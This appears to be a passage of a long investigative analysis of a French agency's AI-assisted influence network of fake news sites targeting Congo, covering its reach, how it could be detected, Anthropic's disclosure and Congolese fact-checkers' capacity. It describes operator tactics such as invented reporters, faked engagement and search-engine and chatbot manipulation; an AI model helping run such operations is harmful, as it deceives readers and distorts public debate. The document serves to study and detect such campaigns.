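|---|---|---|
| One | Spreads in one community on one platform | Supporters of the Congolese army pass the article around on X |
| Two | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The same supporters also post it on Facebook |
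| Three | Spreads in several communities on several social media platforms | Army supporters, traders in Kinshasa and Congolese students in Brussels share it on X, Facebook and TikTok |
| Four | Leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it | A radio station in Kinshasa reads it out in a bulletin |
| Five | A celebrity, candidate or other prominent person amplifies it | A famous singer recommends it to fans |
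| Six | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | A minister suspends a mining permit because of it |

Anthropic put the network in Category Two because the articles appeared on the network's own websites and X accounts, and the company found no evidence that they had spread further. It gave the Malaysian operation the same rating for similar reasons.

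An operation can reach Category Two without any readers, because its operators only have to publish in two places, which they can do by themselves in an afternoon. To reach Category Three or higher, they need other people's help.

The categories also don't correspond to numbers of people. A post read by fifty thousand members of one Facebook group would stay in Category One if it spread no further, while a column in a newspaper with a few hundred readers could lift an operation into Category Four. Brookings presents the scale as a way to assess an operation's impact without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. In the University of Michigan teaching video *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Nimmo discusses the problems with using likes and shares as a substitute for impact, and suggests looking at where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. This is sensible advice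 for ranking operations, but it can't be used to estimate how many people in Kinshasa opened a page.

Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to the operation in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Its operator put material on Radio Lengo Songo every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets carried it too. According to the All Eyes on Wagner project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. A broadcast on the operation's own station is no more of a breakout than an article on its own website, so the rating depends mainly on the local outlets. But a radio station already has listeners, unlike a newly registered website. Across its cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the material, including by FM radio. The French agency had no known access to a radio station, which was a serious handicap in a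 country where most people get their news by radio.

Some influence operations can succeed without reaching many people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that depend on going viral and works less well for others. It proposes a framework that also covers an operation's ties within a community, people's individual conversations with AI, and the information that AI models contain. The paper quotes Anthropic's comment from April 2025 that researchers needed new frameworks in addition to the scale. Anthropic was still using the scale to measure reach in September 2026. If a mining investor paid for the Congo articles to impress a dozen officials, and those officials read them, the operation would have succeeded while remaining in Category Two.

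### The most shared page in the network

However, the network's page for Congolese news became the operation's most shared and most popular account in the first few weeks, which seems to suggest that the page was starting to build a real audience in Congo.

However, the fake personas with ties to Congo, who made up most of the network's early followers, could have made the Congo page popular by themselves. Suppose 200 of the 250 commenting accounts posed as people interested in Congo and followed only that page, while the other 50 each followed one of the remaining 69 outlets. The Congo page would have 200 followers, and the average outlet would have fewer than one. If 40 of the 200 reposted each of five articles a week, the page would get 200 reposts a week. It would be far ahead of every other account in the network without having any real readers.

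The actual numbers could be quite different, because Anthropic gives no follower or repost counts for the page. At least some of the sharing was artificial, since Anthropic describes clusters of commenting accounts that worked together to amplify the material on Congo. "Most popular" is also a ranking within a network whose articles mostly got little response, so even the most popular may have had few readers.

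Operators fake engagement because people and software both treat popularity as a sign of quality. Readers are less suspicious of a news account with 200 followers and some lively replies than of one with none. Social media platforms also tend to recommend posts that are already getting a response, so fake reposts can bring in real readers. The Malaysian operators' dashboard let a user choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and it recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures because they came from the operators' own software, and even accurate figures would not have shown how many people viewed the account.

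The Congolese "digital army" account that followed several of the outlets may have been another fake persona. If real people ran it, it is the only follower in Anthropic's description of the Congo activity that might have come from outside the network, and it could have passed articles on to others who shared its views. But it may have followed the outlets only because they had followed it first. Following back is a common way to gain followers on X and requires no interest in what the other account posts. Anthropic does not report how many followers the account had or whether it ever shared an article.

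Someone with the full list of the network's accounts could answer much of this question by collecting the accounts that reposted the Congo page, removing those on the list, and checking whether the rest had histories that looked human. They would need the old posts, which may be gone if X has suspended the accounts.

### The missing figures

The most useful evidence would be the sites' server logs, which normally record the time of every page request and the visitor's internet address and browser type. LKM Company, or whoever hosted the sites, may still have them. Automated visits would have to be filtered out, because programs that search engines and AI companies use to read new pages can easily outnumber people on an obscure site. Anthropic's judgement would hold if a few dozen human visits per article remained, but not if there were tens of thousands.

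Search referrals would show whether the agency's optimisation worked. Google gives a site's owner a list of the searches in which its pages appeared, with the number of people who saw each result and the number who clicked. The list would help distinguish readers who searched for an outlet by name, and so had already heard of it, from those who searched for the terms of the minerals agreement and were given the agency's version.

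A breakdown of readers by country matters most for Congo. Internet addresses show roughly where visitors are, so the logs could separate readers in Kinshasa from those in Brussels or Paris. But a virtual private network can make a reader in Goma appear to be in Europe. Mobile operators also often put many customers behind one address, so counting addresses would understate the number of readers on Congolese phones.

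Even perfect logs would miss anyone who read a copy on WhatsApp or Facebook. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so its owner, Meta, can't search them for a particular article. Public Facebook posts are easier to study, but in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many journalists used for this, and only approved researchers can use its replacement. A search for links to the 70 domains would also miss screenshots and pasted text. Fact-checkers who invite the public to send in doubtful messages have a small sample of what people share, and could search it for phrases from the articles.

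Anthropic mentions none of these figures and may not have had them when it rated the network. The agency misused Anthropic's own model, so a finding that the company stopped the operation before it reached an audience reflects well on the company. This calls for some caution, though Anthropic did give its Bangui case a much worse rating. A more practical problem is that "no evidence of breakout" depends on where and how hard someone looked, and Anthropic does not describe a search of Congolese radio or Facebook groups.

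No independent measurement of the sites' readership seems to exist. The Radio France Internationale report that PressAfrik republished repeats the company's numbers of articles, sites and accounts and adds nothing about readers. Outsiders can measure an audience when the material is public. NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views for five false stories about France that the Russian operation Storm-1516 published between December 2024 and March 2025. Those stories circulated before NewsGuard had found the operation's 139 fake French news sites, which suggests that a hoax can reach a large audience without a network of imitation newspapers.

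Exposing an operation can bring it more attention than it attracted on its own. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (August 2026) reported that very few internet users had directly seen fake content about three French politicians, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, although the media had covered it widely. Something similar probably happened with the Congo articles. More Congolese people may have heard about the fake newspapers from Radio France Internationale than read one.

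### Search engines, chatbots and other indirect routes

The agency wrote its articles to rank well in search engines, so even a site that nobody follows can reach people searching for information. This works best on topics that few other pages cover. A search for news of the war in eastern Congo returns Reuters and Radio Okapi, but a search for an obscure mining permit may return almost nothing, so even a poor page can come first.

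But the agency's method had weaknesses. Search engines give less weight to links between a site's own pages than to links from other people's sites, and new outlets have few of those. The commenting accounts did little to make up for this, because X tags links in posts as ones search engines should give little or no weight. Since March 2024, Google's spam rules have also covered pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Some of the 8,913 articles may well have evaded detection, but it would be surprising if most did.

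AI chatbots are a newer way for a site's articles to reach people. A chatbot that searches the web combines several pages into one answer, and the user may never open any of them. The site's logs would then show a visit from a program and no human reader, even though a person had taken in the article's argument. Low traffic therefore doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes another apparent attempt to influence search engines and AI assistants. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 reports without named authors in little over a week. The French agency's whole network published about as much in a slow week. The number of reports shows what the firm attempted, but not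 whether it succeeded.

There is some evidence that such attempts can succeed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Réponse de l'entreprise* lists an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation claims about a third of the time and cited sources created in Moscow. Anthropic was among the developers that did not respond when the centre asked about the findings. The audit dates from 2024, and chatbots have changed so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to late 2026. It also concerned known falsehoods, which a developer can look up, whereas a slanted article about a real minerals agreement would be harder for a chatbot to reject. Anyone could check whether chatbots cite the agency's sites by asking several of them about Congolese mining and comparing their citations with the sample of domain names that Anthropic released. Nobody seems to have published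 such a test so far.

Readers abroad may have mattered more to a client than readers in Congo, and they could eventually have passed the articles on to people there. Both ideas are plausible, but there is no evidence for either in this case. Few people in the United States, Brazil or France know enough about the Kivus to notice a slant. A US congressional aide who looks up M23 before a hearing adds only one reader to the traffic figures, but could be very valuable to a client. Congolese people living in Europe also send articles home to their relatives.

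The quickest way to reach Congolese readers would have been through a real newsroom. Russian-linked operators have used this method elsewhere in Africa. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, published in August 2026 and produced with Code for Africa, a network of technologists and journalists, identified 44 ghost reporters and fake experts who had been spreading pro-Kremlin views through African news outlets since 2021. An invented reporter with a column in a real newspaper reaches that newspaper's existing readers. The French agency invented the newspapers as well as the reporters, so it had to build an audience from nothing.

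A Congolese site could still have copied one of the network's articles, just as local news sites had shared the misleading claim about Dan Gertler. Unlike a WhatsApp message, a copy on a public website would be fairly easy to find, because a researcher could search Congolese sites for an unusual sentence from each of the 318 articles. Nobody has reported finding a copy, but it isn't clear that anybody has looked.

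### Small accounts with large audiences in the Sahel

A low follower count is weak evidence of low reach, as a case from West Africa shows. In March 2026, fact-checkers at Radio France Internationale and the television channel France 24 published an investigation into a group of accounts that posed as news media and attacked the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. An English version is on allAfrica under the title *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*.

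The two main accounts were small. Scoop Africa had 2,000 followers on X and 20,000 on Facebook, and La Dépêche africaine had 10,000 on X and 1,800 on Facebook. Yet on 1 March, one of La Dépêche africaine's posts on X passed 500,000 views. The post was about an AI-made fake news bulletin in which a presenter on Burkina Faso's state television announced that the country's leader was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. Scoop Africa published the video at 1.04 am, and La Dépêche africaine shared it four minutes later. Other users shared it thousands of times, even after the broadcaster disowned it.

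According to allAfrica, the group took part in at least ten campaigns, which reached millions of users. The article doesn't explain how the investigators arrived at "millions", and views on X don't measure how many people saw a post. It also says another account, La Voix du Faso, had an audience of more than 13 million on TikTok, which could mean followers or views. Harouna Drabo, a journalist who specialises in influence campaigns in French-speaking Africa, told the investigators that journalists sometimes picked up the group's fake news, and that contacts in the region confirmed it was reaching ordinary people. If those journalists worked for mainstream media, the operation belongs in Category Four.

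The accounts in the Sahel had several advantages over the French agency's outlets. They used video, imitated a broadcaster that people already knew, and were active on Facebook and TikTok as well as X. Their stories were also startling. People are much more likely to forward a story like "Burkina Faso sends troops to Iran" than a favourable commentary on mineral diplomacy.

A fabricated site can attract attention in the same way. In June 2025, while the agency was still registering domains, the website CourrierFrance24.fr posed as France 24 and claimed that the French nuclear company Orano was quietly shipping depleted uranium waste to Armenia. Fake X accounts spread the story, and their posts reached a wide audience, according to *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington.

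The false stories in the Sahel also provoked denials. Burkina Faso's state broadcaster disowned the video, and the Russian embassy in Mali denied a separate claim that Moscow had told its citizens to leave. Journalists can learn from public denials like these that a story is spreading. No comparable denial of a story from the French network has come to light, which fits the view that few people saw its articles. The lack of denials would be stronger evidence if the articles had contained obvious hoaxes, because an accurate report with a slanted first paragraph is unlikely to draw a denial even if many people read it.

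### Readers inside Congo

The network probably had few real readers in Congo. It published on websites and X in a country where people mainly use radio and WhatsApp, its own fake accounts can explain its early popularity, and nobody has produced a Congolese broadcast, article or official statement that used its material. "Few" could still mean anything from a handful of people to several tens of thousands. Nobody who has examined the case so far could have detected a small readership on WhatsApp.

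Low reach would be enough to explain why journalists noticed nothing. Congo has roughly 30 million internet users. Suppose 10,000 of them saw at least one of the articles, and journalists were ten times as likely as other users to see one. One journalist in 300 would then have seen an article, and a reporter who asked ten journalists chosen at random would have a 97 per cent chance of finding none who had. With 100,000 readers, the chance would be about 71 per cent. It would fall below 2 per cent only with about a million readers.

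The same arithmetic limits what the journalists' answers can show about the size of the audience. The answers are evidence against a readership in the millions, but they are little help in telling a hundred readers from a hundred thousand. They are even weaker evidence if some journalists saw an article and forgot it, or never connected it with the operation.

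## How the network was detected and who was told

Anthropic says it identified the agency's Claude account through "ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region". It doesn't name the region or credit anyone outside the company with a tip. Outsiders, who couldn't see the account, would have had to start with a web page or an X account and trace it to the people behind it. That was possible in 2025 because many of the signs were on the open web, but someone would have needed a reason to look.

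### Signs inside Claude and signs on the open web

Anthropic's investigators could read the agency's prompts, so they could see one customer asking for opposite versions of the same story. A reader would have had to find both versions and guess that they had the same author. The investigators also had whatever details the customer gave when opening the account. They could also have searched the web for a distinctive sentence that Claude had written, which would have led them to one of the sites.

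Outsiders had weaker evidence, and each piece of it could have had an honest explanation.

| Sign | Who could have seen it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking for opposite versions of one story | Anthropic | A publisher has editions for different readers |
| The customer's account details | Anthropic | An agency is writing for a client's genuine sites |
| Registration of all the domains within ten weeks | Anyone with a list of the sites | A media group is launching local editions |
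| Shared hosting | Anyone with a list of the sites, in part | Unrelated sites often share a server |
| A common deployment identifier | The hosting company, and perhaps anyone | One web designer built all the sites |
| Near-identical articles | Anyone who found two of them | The sites subscribe to the same news agency |
| Authors with no trace elsewhere | Anyone | Reporters in danger use pseudonyms |
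| AI-generated profile photos | Any X user | People hide their faces for privacy |
| Commenting accounts that mostly date from the same two months | Any X user | A crisis brings new people to X |

Registration dates are easy to check in WHOIS, the public directory of domain names, which lists them for most domains. Because of European privacy rules, many entries no longer show the owner's name, but they often still show a country. Someone who looked up a supposed local paper from the interior of Brazil and found a new domain with an owner in France would have had good reason to investigate further.

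Shared hosting is less useful, because one server can hold thousands of unrelated sites, and many sites use a protective service that hides the server's real address. The deployment identifier is much stronger evidence. Anthropic singles it out as the indicator that "ties the network to one account", and a hosting company could use it to look up the customer. A reader could have found it only if it was public. Some hosting platforms put such identifiers in a domain's technical records or in the page's code, where anyone can search for them, and others keep them internal. Anthropic doesn't say which kind this was.

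Every X profile shows the month its owner joined. Since November 2025, X has also shown the country where it believes the account is based. An account that claimed to belong to a resident of Bukavu but appeared to be in France would be worth checking, although a real account run by a Congolese student in Lyon would look the same.

In Congo, a byline with no history is weak evidence that the reporter was invented, because a journalist in Goma who criticises M23 has good reason to write under a false name. The lack of history becomes suspicious when it extends to a whole newsroom, and more so when it extends to 70 newsrooms.

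### Three minutes on 11 September 2025

The clearest outward sign of the network came on 11 September 2025, when its websites published near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, while many X accounts spread the links.

Several newsrooms are very unlikely to publish articles on the same subject within three minutes of each other by accident. If *k* newsrooms each publish one at a random moment in a twelve-hour day, the chance that all of them publish within three minutes is approximately *k* × *r*^(*k*−1), where *r* is 3 minutes divided by 720, or 1/240. For two newsrooms that is about 1 in 120, so anyone who follows a few hundred sites will often see such pairs. For five it is about 1 in 660 million. Anthropic does not say how many sites took part, but a handful would be enough to make coincidence very unlikely.

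Dozens of real newspapers may post the same Reuters dispatch within minutes because their software does it automatically, and a press release under embargo has a similar effect. The timing therefore shows that the sites were coordinated, but not whether they were deceiving anyone. An honest site, however, credits the agency and has no need to adjust a dispatch's tone for each region or publish it under an invented reporter's name.

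Global Witness exposed an earlier campaign about Congo by spotting copied text. AfricaNews and Scoop RDC had published articles on Dan Gertler that were identical apart from the introductory paragraph, although each site credited its own "editorial staff". A third site, Ouragan.cd, ran an identically worded article the next morning without naming an author, according to openDemocracy. The articles appeared in July 2025. Global Witness had no access to anyone's prompts and published its findings about four months later, in late November, as allAfrica's copy shows.

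A simple program can find near-copies like these. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each article, then divides the number of runs two articles share by the number of different runs in the two combined. Identical articles score 1. Separate reports of the same event usually score close to 0, unless they quote the same speech at length. If the operators had replaced every tenth word of an article, half of its five-word runs would have survived, and the original and the altered copy would still have scored one third, far too high for independent reporting.

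The computing would have cost almost nothing. Checking 70 sites every five minutes takes about 20,000 page requests a day, and even at 60 new articles a day there are only 1,770 pairs to compare. A laptop could do it. Nobody even had to be watching on the day, because news pages usually carry their publication time in the code, so a researcher could have reconstructed the burst weeks later from pages that were still online. (An operator can falsify the time, but this one apparently had not bothered to stagger the articles.)

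The main difficulty was knowing which 70 sites to watch. A list of Congolese media would not have included them, and a list of every news site in the world would have produced far more pairs of articles to examine, most of them legitimate agency copy. Comparing words also fails between French and Portuguese unless the program translates the articles first. Anthropic doesn't say what languages the articles of 11 September were in.

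A reader who found one of the articles odd might have exposed the network more easily by searching the web for a sentence from it, in quotation marks. If the search engine had indexed another site's version and the operators had left that sentence unchanged, the search would have turned up a second supposedly local paper with the same story and a different byline. An investigator could then have compared the two sites' registration dates and hosting, which might have led to more sites. But this depended on a suspicious reader, and the network had few readers, which probably helped to hide it.

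### A French journalist's list of 15,000 sites

Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next.ink, has done similar work on a much larger scale. At the start of 2024 his Google Alerts, the emails Google sends when a chosen term appears on a new page, began to point him to news sites he had never heard of, whose journalists did not exist. According to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), Manach had identified about 75 AI-generated sites by May 2024, more than 250 by September and more than 500 by December. His list had reached 1,000 sites by February 2025, when he published his first articles about it, and 15,000 in French alone by July 2026.

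Some of his students helped him examine the early sites and found that at least a quarter of them consisted of plagiarised articles. As the list grew, he brought in CheckNews, the fact-checking desk of the newspaper Libération.

Manach doesn't use software designed to detect AI-written text, because he finds that it too often flags human writing and misses machine writing. He looks mostly at evidence outside the text, such as how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists, and which company the site's legal notice names as its publisher. He also looks for other domains with the same owner or the same advertising identifier, the code an advertising company uses to pay a site. Advertising income from sites with the same identifier goes to the same place.

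Most of these checks would have worked on the French agency's outlets, because the authors were invented and the registrations were close together. The advertising identifier would have helped only if the sites carried advertisements, and Anthropic doesn't mention any. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Anthropic's sample of domains with Manach's list, though it would be easy to make. A match would mean that a journalist had found part of the network by himself.

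Manach's results do not show that he would have found the network, though. Most of the sites on his list exist to earn advertising money, which requires Google to recommend them to millions of people. In December, according to Jordaan, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie found that the 250 most recommended sites had 15 to 16 million visitors a month. Sites that popular are bound to be noticed. Manach's question was also simpler, because he only needed to identify the publishers, and fewer than 300 of them had launched more than three quarters of the sites. A journalist investigating the Congo articles would also want to know who paid for them.

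### What the dates allow

The operators registered the domains and created most of the commenting accounts in mid-2025. The burst of near-identical articles came on 11 September 2025. Anthropic banned the account at some point between then and 10 September 2026, when it published its findings, but it gives no date for the ban.

The ban can be dated only to the period that Anthropic's report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. That puts it between eleven weeks and almost a year after the burst. The public learned of the network when Anthropic published the report, between ten days and about forty weeks after the ban.

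It is also unclear when Anthropic first noticed the burst. The company writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", meaning that fake accounts or sites were acting together while posing as independent. Its investigators could have seen the articles appear that day. In that case the account stayed open for at least eleven more weeks, perhaps because they wanted to map the rest of the network before alerting its operators. But they could equally have found the account later and discovered that day's events by looking back through what the sites had published, perhaps as late as August 2026. The evidence therefore doesn't establish either that Anthropic knew for a year and kept quiet or that it acted at once.

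### The tips about Bangui and Kenya

Outsiders prompted two of the other African investigations in Anthropic's report. In the Central African Republic, the tip came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which had obtained two invoices from April and May 2026. The invoices were for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, at a little over €20 a month each, and the billing address was a building of tourist flats in central Madrid. The investigators looked up other accounts associated with the two email addresses on the invoices and traced them to one man, the local coordinator of Politology, an organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls.

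The project gave the information to both companies. OpenAI connected it to a group of ChatGPT accounts, suspended them, and told the investigators that the users had mostly been translating and summarising press reviews. Anthropic confirmed receipt and said it was looking into the account, but had shared nothing more when the project published its article. It credited the tip in September. The later invoice dates from May and Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the company removed the account within about four months of receiving the tip.

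Like the French agency's prompts, many of the requests from Bangui looked ordinary, and All Eyes on Wagner says such tasks would not immediately trigger an AI company's safeguards. An invoice with a name on it is easier to recognize as evidence, but investigators could not have found one by reading prompts.

In the Kenyan case, the tip came from a competitor, OpenAI, which told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic then found a user who was asking Claude for political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, under hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. The same person used an identical template to promote shops, with a link in every fifth post. A Kenyan reporter could have noticed the repetitive posts under the hashtag, but the investigation began with information shared between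 two American companies.

Of these three cases, only the one in Bangui had outside investigators who already knew the people involved and could confirm their identities for Anthropic. In the Congolese case, Anthropic never learned who the clients were. Some Congolese journalists might have recognised whose interests a particular article served, but they would not necessarily have been able to name the clients. All Eyes on Wagner had spent months on leaked documents about Politology before the invoices turned up, and nobody is known to have had comparable material on LKM Company.

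### Who received the indicators

The report opens with a general statement that Anthropic shared intelligence "with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". The section on the Congo network lists indicators (domain names and other technical traces) "to support action by other industry partners". It names no partner and doesn't say whether X suspended the accounts or the hosting company closed the sites. Anthropic also mentions research partners in the Russian and Iranian cases, and the platforms that carried the videos in the Bangladeshi one. The shorter list for Congo may reflect a real difference or just how the paragraph was drafted.

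Nothing public shows that Anthropic contacted a Congolese newsroom. Sovon's headline, which Tolerance.ca carries, is consistent with no contact, though he could easily have missed a private message to one fact-checker in Kinshasa. It is also unclear which country's "authorities" are meant. The French authorities would have been the obvious ones to tell about a French company. Telling the Congolese authorities would have been awkward, because the articles usually took their side.

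Most French-speaking newsrooms effectively received notice on 13 September, when PressAfrik carried Radio France Internationale's summary. Its paragraph on Congo gives the number of sites but not their addresses. To search a newsroom's archive for them, an editor had to find the sample in the English report and restore the domain names, which Anthropic had altered slightly to prevent accidental clicks. The sample covers only some of the outlets, so the editor would presumably have had to ask Anthropic for the rest.

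Companies normally share information about influence operations in this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* discusses one such campaign alongside earlier Russian efforts. Meta disrupted that campaign's activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI had sent it. Sharing information with platforms makes sense when the goal is to close accounts, because only the platforms can close them.

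African investigators have helped in other cases. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, describes a Russian media campaign that OpenAI removed from its platforms after a partner organisation shared information. Forensic analysts at Code for Africa verified the campaign. All Eyes on Wagner reports that Code for Africa also looked into "Dr. Manuel Godsin", the supposed author of articles that a ChatGPT user had generated, and found no credible trace of him. So the Congo list could have gone to at least one African organisation with experience of checking invented authors.

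### Whether to tell newsrooms early

The most developed proposal for notifying the people affected concerns victims of surveillance. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, published in October 2026, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) called on AI companies to help stop governments from using their products against people abroad. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but AI companies have a harder task because an exile whom a government is tracking with Claude may never have used Claude. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in formats and languages that people understand, according to anoni.net's English account, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind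 or xAI.

Pundyk and colleagues want companies to treat cross-border repression as a separate category from influence operations, and they were not writing about newsrooms. A late warning can also do more harm to an exile, who may lose contact with relatives or end up in prison, than to an editor, who has probably, at worst, quoted a fake newspaper.

Newsrooms are much easier to reach than a scattered community of exiles because they publish their addresses. Anthropic may also have known which ones to write to, since the prompts for the rewritten articles probably contained the originals or links to them. A reporter in Goma who had written one of those originals would have had a personal interest in knowing that a slanted version was circulating under an invented name. If that version could be traced back to the original, M23 might have blamed the reporter for the slant, even though someone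 else had added it.

An early warning would also have let newsrooms save pages and X posts as evidence before they disappeared, and tell Anthropic whether any of the material had reached the radio.

The main argument against warning newsrooms is that the warning could have leaked to the operators, who could then have deleted the sites and moved to another company's model. The client might have had friends in a newsroom, and since Anthropic didn't know who the client was, it couldn't have known which newsrooms to avoid. Some Congolese news sites had spread the misleading claim about Gertler. A warning could also have accused a company wrongly or drawn attention to articles that hardly anyone had read.

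Most of these objections are much weaker once the account is closed. The operators learn from the ban that Anthropic has found them, so there is little reason for secrecy after that. Anthropic could also have shared the domain names, which were already public, without naming LKM Company. The risk of unwanted publicity remains, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it published the report. Sending a confidential list to a few fact-checkers soon after the ban would have had very little downside for the company.

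How much getting the list earlier would have helped Congolese newsrooms depends on when Anthropic closed the account, and that date is missing. If it was the end of August 2026, they would have gained about ten days. If it was the beginning of December 2025, they could have had the list when M23 marched into Uvira.

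## What African newsrooms can detect

A Congolese newsroom that received the list of domain names early would still have needed someone who could use it. Fact-checkers in Congo mostly do claim checking, which means testing whether one statement, image or video is true. Recognising the French agency's sites as a single operation takes network investigation, which even a very good claim checker may never have tried. It involves finding the sites, accounts and owners that operate together behind many items of content.

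### A photograph of a cyclist

On 12 and 13 July 2026, a photograph that appeared to show Miguel Masaisai riding in a lorry went viral on Facebook. Masaisai was attempting Pedals for Peace, a bicycle journey he meant as both a sporting and a civic challenge. Several people who posted the photograph hinted that he wasn't really cycling the route.

Journalists on Radio Okapi's fact-checking programme, *Les faits sont sacrés* ("Facts are sacred"), examined the picture and concluded that someone had altered it with AI. The recording is dated 14 July, so they seem to have needed no more than two days. The written version, Radio Okapi's *Pedals for peace : une photo de Miguel Masaisai manipulée par IA* (2026), went online on 20 July. Its headline gives the verdict, but the explanation is only in the broadcast. This suits a country where many people listen to the radio, but another newsroom could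 not repeat the check from the web page.

The programme's other checks rely mainly on reverse image search, in which a search engine reduces a picture to numbers that describe its shapes and colours, then looks for pictures with similar numbers. If someone has pasted a person into a photograph, the search may find the original without that person. Radio Okapi's *Bill Gates n’a pas participé à une rencontre avec Joseph Kabila* (2026) checked a picture that supposedly showed Bill Gates with Paul Kagame and Congo's former president Joseph Kabila. The search led to a photograph of Gates and Kagame alone, in Kagame's office in Kigali.

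The same method works on genuine footage with a false caption. From 7 July, people shared a video on WhatsApp, claiming it showed a massacre of newly trained Congolese soldiers who had fled the fight against M23. According to Radio Okapi's *Une opération policière RSA, présentée à tort comme un massacre de militaires* (2026), it showed a police operation in Gauteng province, South Africa. Radio Okapi published the correction sixteen days after the video began to circulate.

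The journalists also check claims by telephone. When a photograph appeared to show the transport minister, Jean-Pierre Bemba, holding meat from a whale stranded on the Atlantic coast, they found the original picture and then called the provincial head of the conservation agency. Radio Okapi's *Moanda : la baleine a n’a pas été dépiécé* (2026) reports that he confirmed workers had buried the whale whole. A call can be weak evidence when the person who answers has a stake in the claim. In Radio Okapi's *Faux : Le BC Génération Espoir de Lubumbashi n’est pas bloqué à Kinshasa* (2026), the verdict that a basketball club had not stranded its players for lack of money seems to rest on the club president's word.

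Images generated entirely by AI are harder to detect because there is no original to find. Radio Okapi's *Ces images de prétendus soldats français capturés à l'EST de la RDC* (2026) deals with some that supposedly show French soldiers captured in eastern DRC. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1098* records that PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organisation, found no credible source for a picture of Kagame in an M23 uniform and then turned to AI-detection tools.

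### Why this would not reveal the network

Each of these checks began with a claim that could be false, and many of the French agency's articles may not have contained such a claim. A check of the invented story about the rusty bridge in Maniema would have ended with the verdict "true". A reverse image search on a photograph in such an article might have led to a news agency, but real newspapers use agency pictures too.

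Checking more articles wouldn't have helped much. Radio Okapi published at least five of these checks on its website in July 2026. At five a month, it would need more than five years to check the network's 318 articles on Congo. Many of the verdicts would probably be "true", and checking the articles one by one would give Radio Okapi no particular reason to ask who owned the sites.

A network investigator first asks who owns the sites and may never need to decide whether an article is accurate. The evidence consists of registration records, copied wording, posting times and account histories, so the investigator needs some skill with data and a habit of saving pages before they disappear. The work also has no obvious end, because someone who has found ten linked sites doesn't know how many more exist, whereas a claim checker can stop after finding the original photograph. Publishing the findings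 usually means accusing somebody, so a careful editor will want a lawyer to read them first.

Code for Africa and Forbidden Stories spent six months investigating the online-influence industry, partly undercover, before they could show that Anita Pettit, supposedly a French-Ghanaian investigative reporter, did not exist. Daily Maverick's *Age of Disinformation* reports that the Israeli private intelligence company Percepto International had created her. A two-person desk that lent one member to such a project would lose a quarter of its fact-checks for the year.

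A single reporter can uncover a smaller network. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *6 Tools and 6 Techniques Reporters Can Use to Unmask the Actors* (2020) draws on Alexandre Capron's investigation of five popular Facebook pages that attributed invented quotations about COVID-19 to presidents and medical authorities. The pages seemed designed to exploit resentments in Congo. EU DisinfoLab's *How an Africa-based network built fake media outlets and clickbait health scams* describes another case from the pandemic, in which France 24 and a Brussels research group linked about a dozen sites, some posing as news outlets, to one profit-making operation. Those investigators had an advantage over anyone investigating the French agency, because the false health claims had already drawn attention.

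### Congo's fact-checking teams

There are few current figures for the staff and budgets of Congo's fact-checking teams, so any account of their capacity is rough. Radio Okapi is the best equipped of the newsrooms that check claims. It has FM transmitters in ten cities, from Matadi near the coast to Goma and Bunia in the east, and local reporters who can visit a place or call someone there. It publishes its checks online in French. The specialist teams take their names from local languages. *Balobaki* is Lingala for "they said", and *eleza* is Swahili for "explain".

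Their money comes mostly from abroad, and much of it has become less secure. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that summer, which ended many grants to independent media. Radio Okapi depends on the UN peacekeeping mission, and late in 2025 the UN told its missions to cut spending because member states had not paid their dues. Meta had paid fact-checkers in many countries to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. It ended those payments in the United States in 2025, which left its partners elsewhere unsure how long theirs would last.

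Each Congolese team's losses do not seem to be public, but the worldwide trend is poor. In April 2026 *The Repost*, a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reported that the International Fact-Checking Network's annual census painted a "grim picture".

Restoring the earlier funding would not by itself have exposed the network. Meta paid its partners to rate individual posts, and a team that earns its income from ratings has little reason to spend half a year investigating who owns a group of websites. Donors who want to count results also find fact-checks easier to count than investigations.

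The same few people also have to deal with other rumours. Radio Okapi's *Lutte contre la desinformation* covered community leaders in Mambasa, a town in the north-east, who were trying in July 2026 to counter disinformation that was hampering the response to Ebola. A false belief about Ebola can stop a sick person from going to a clinic.

### Threats to journalists

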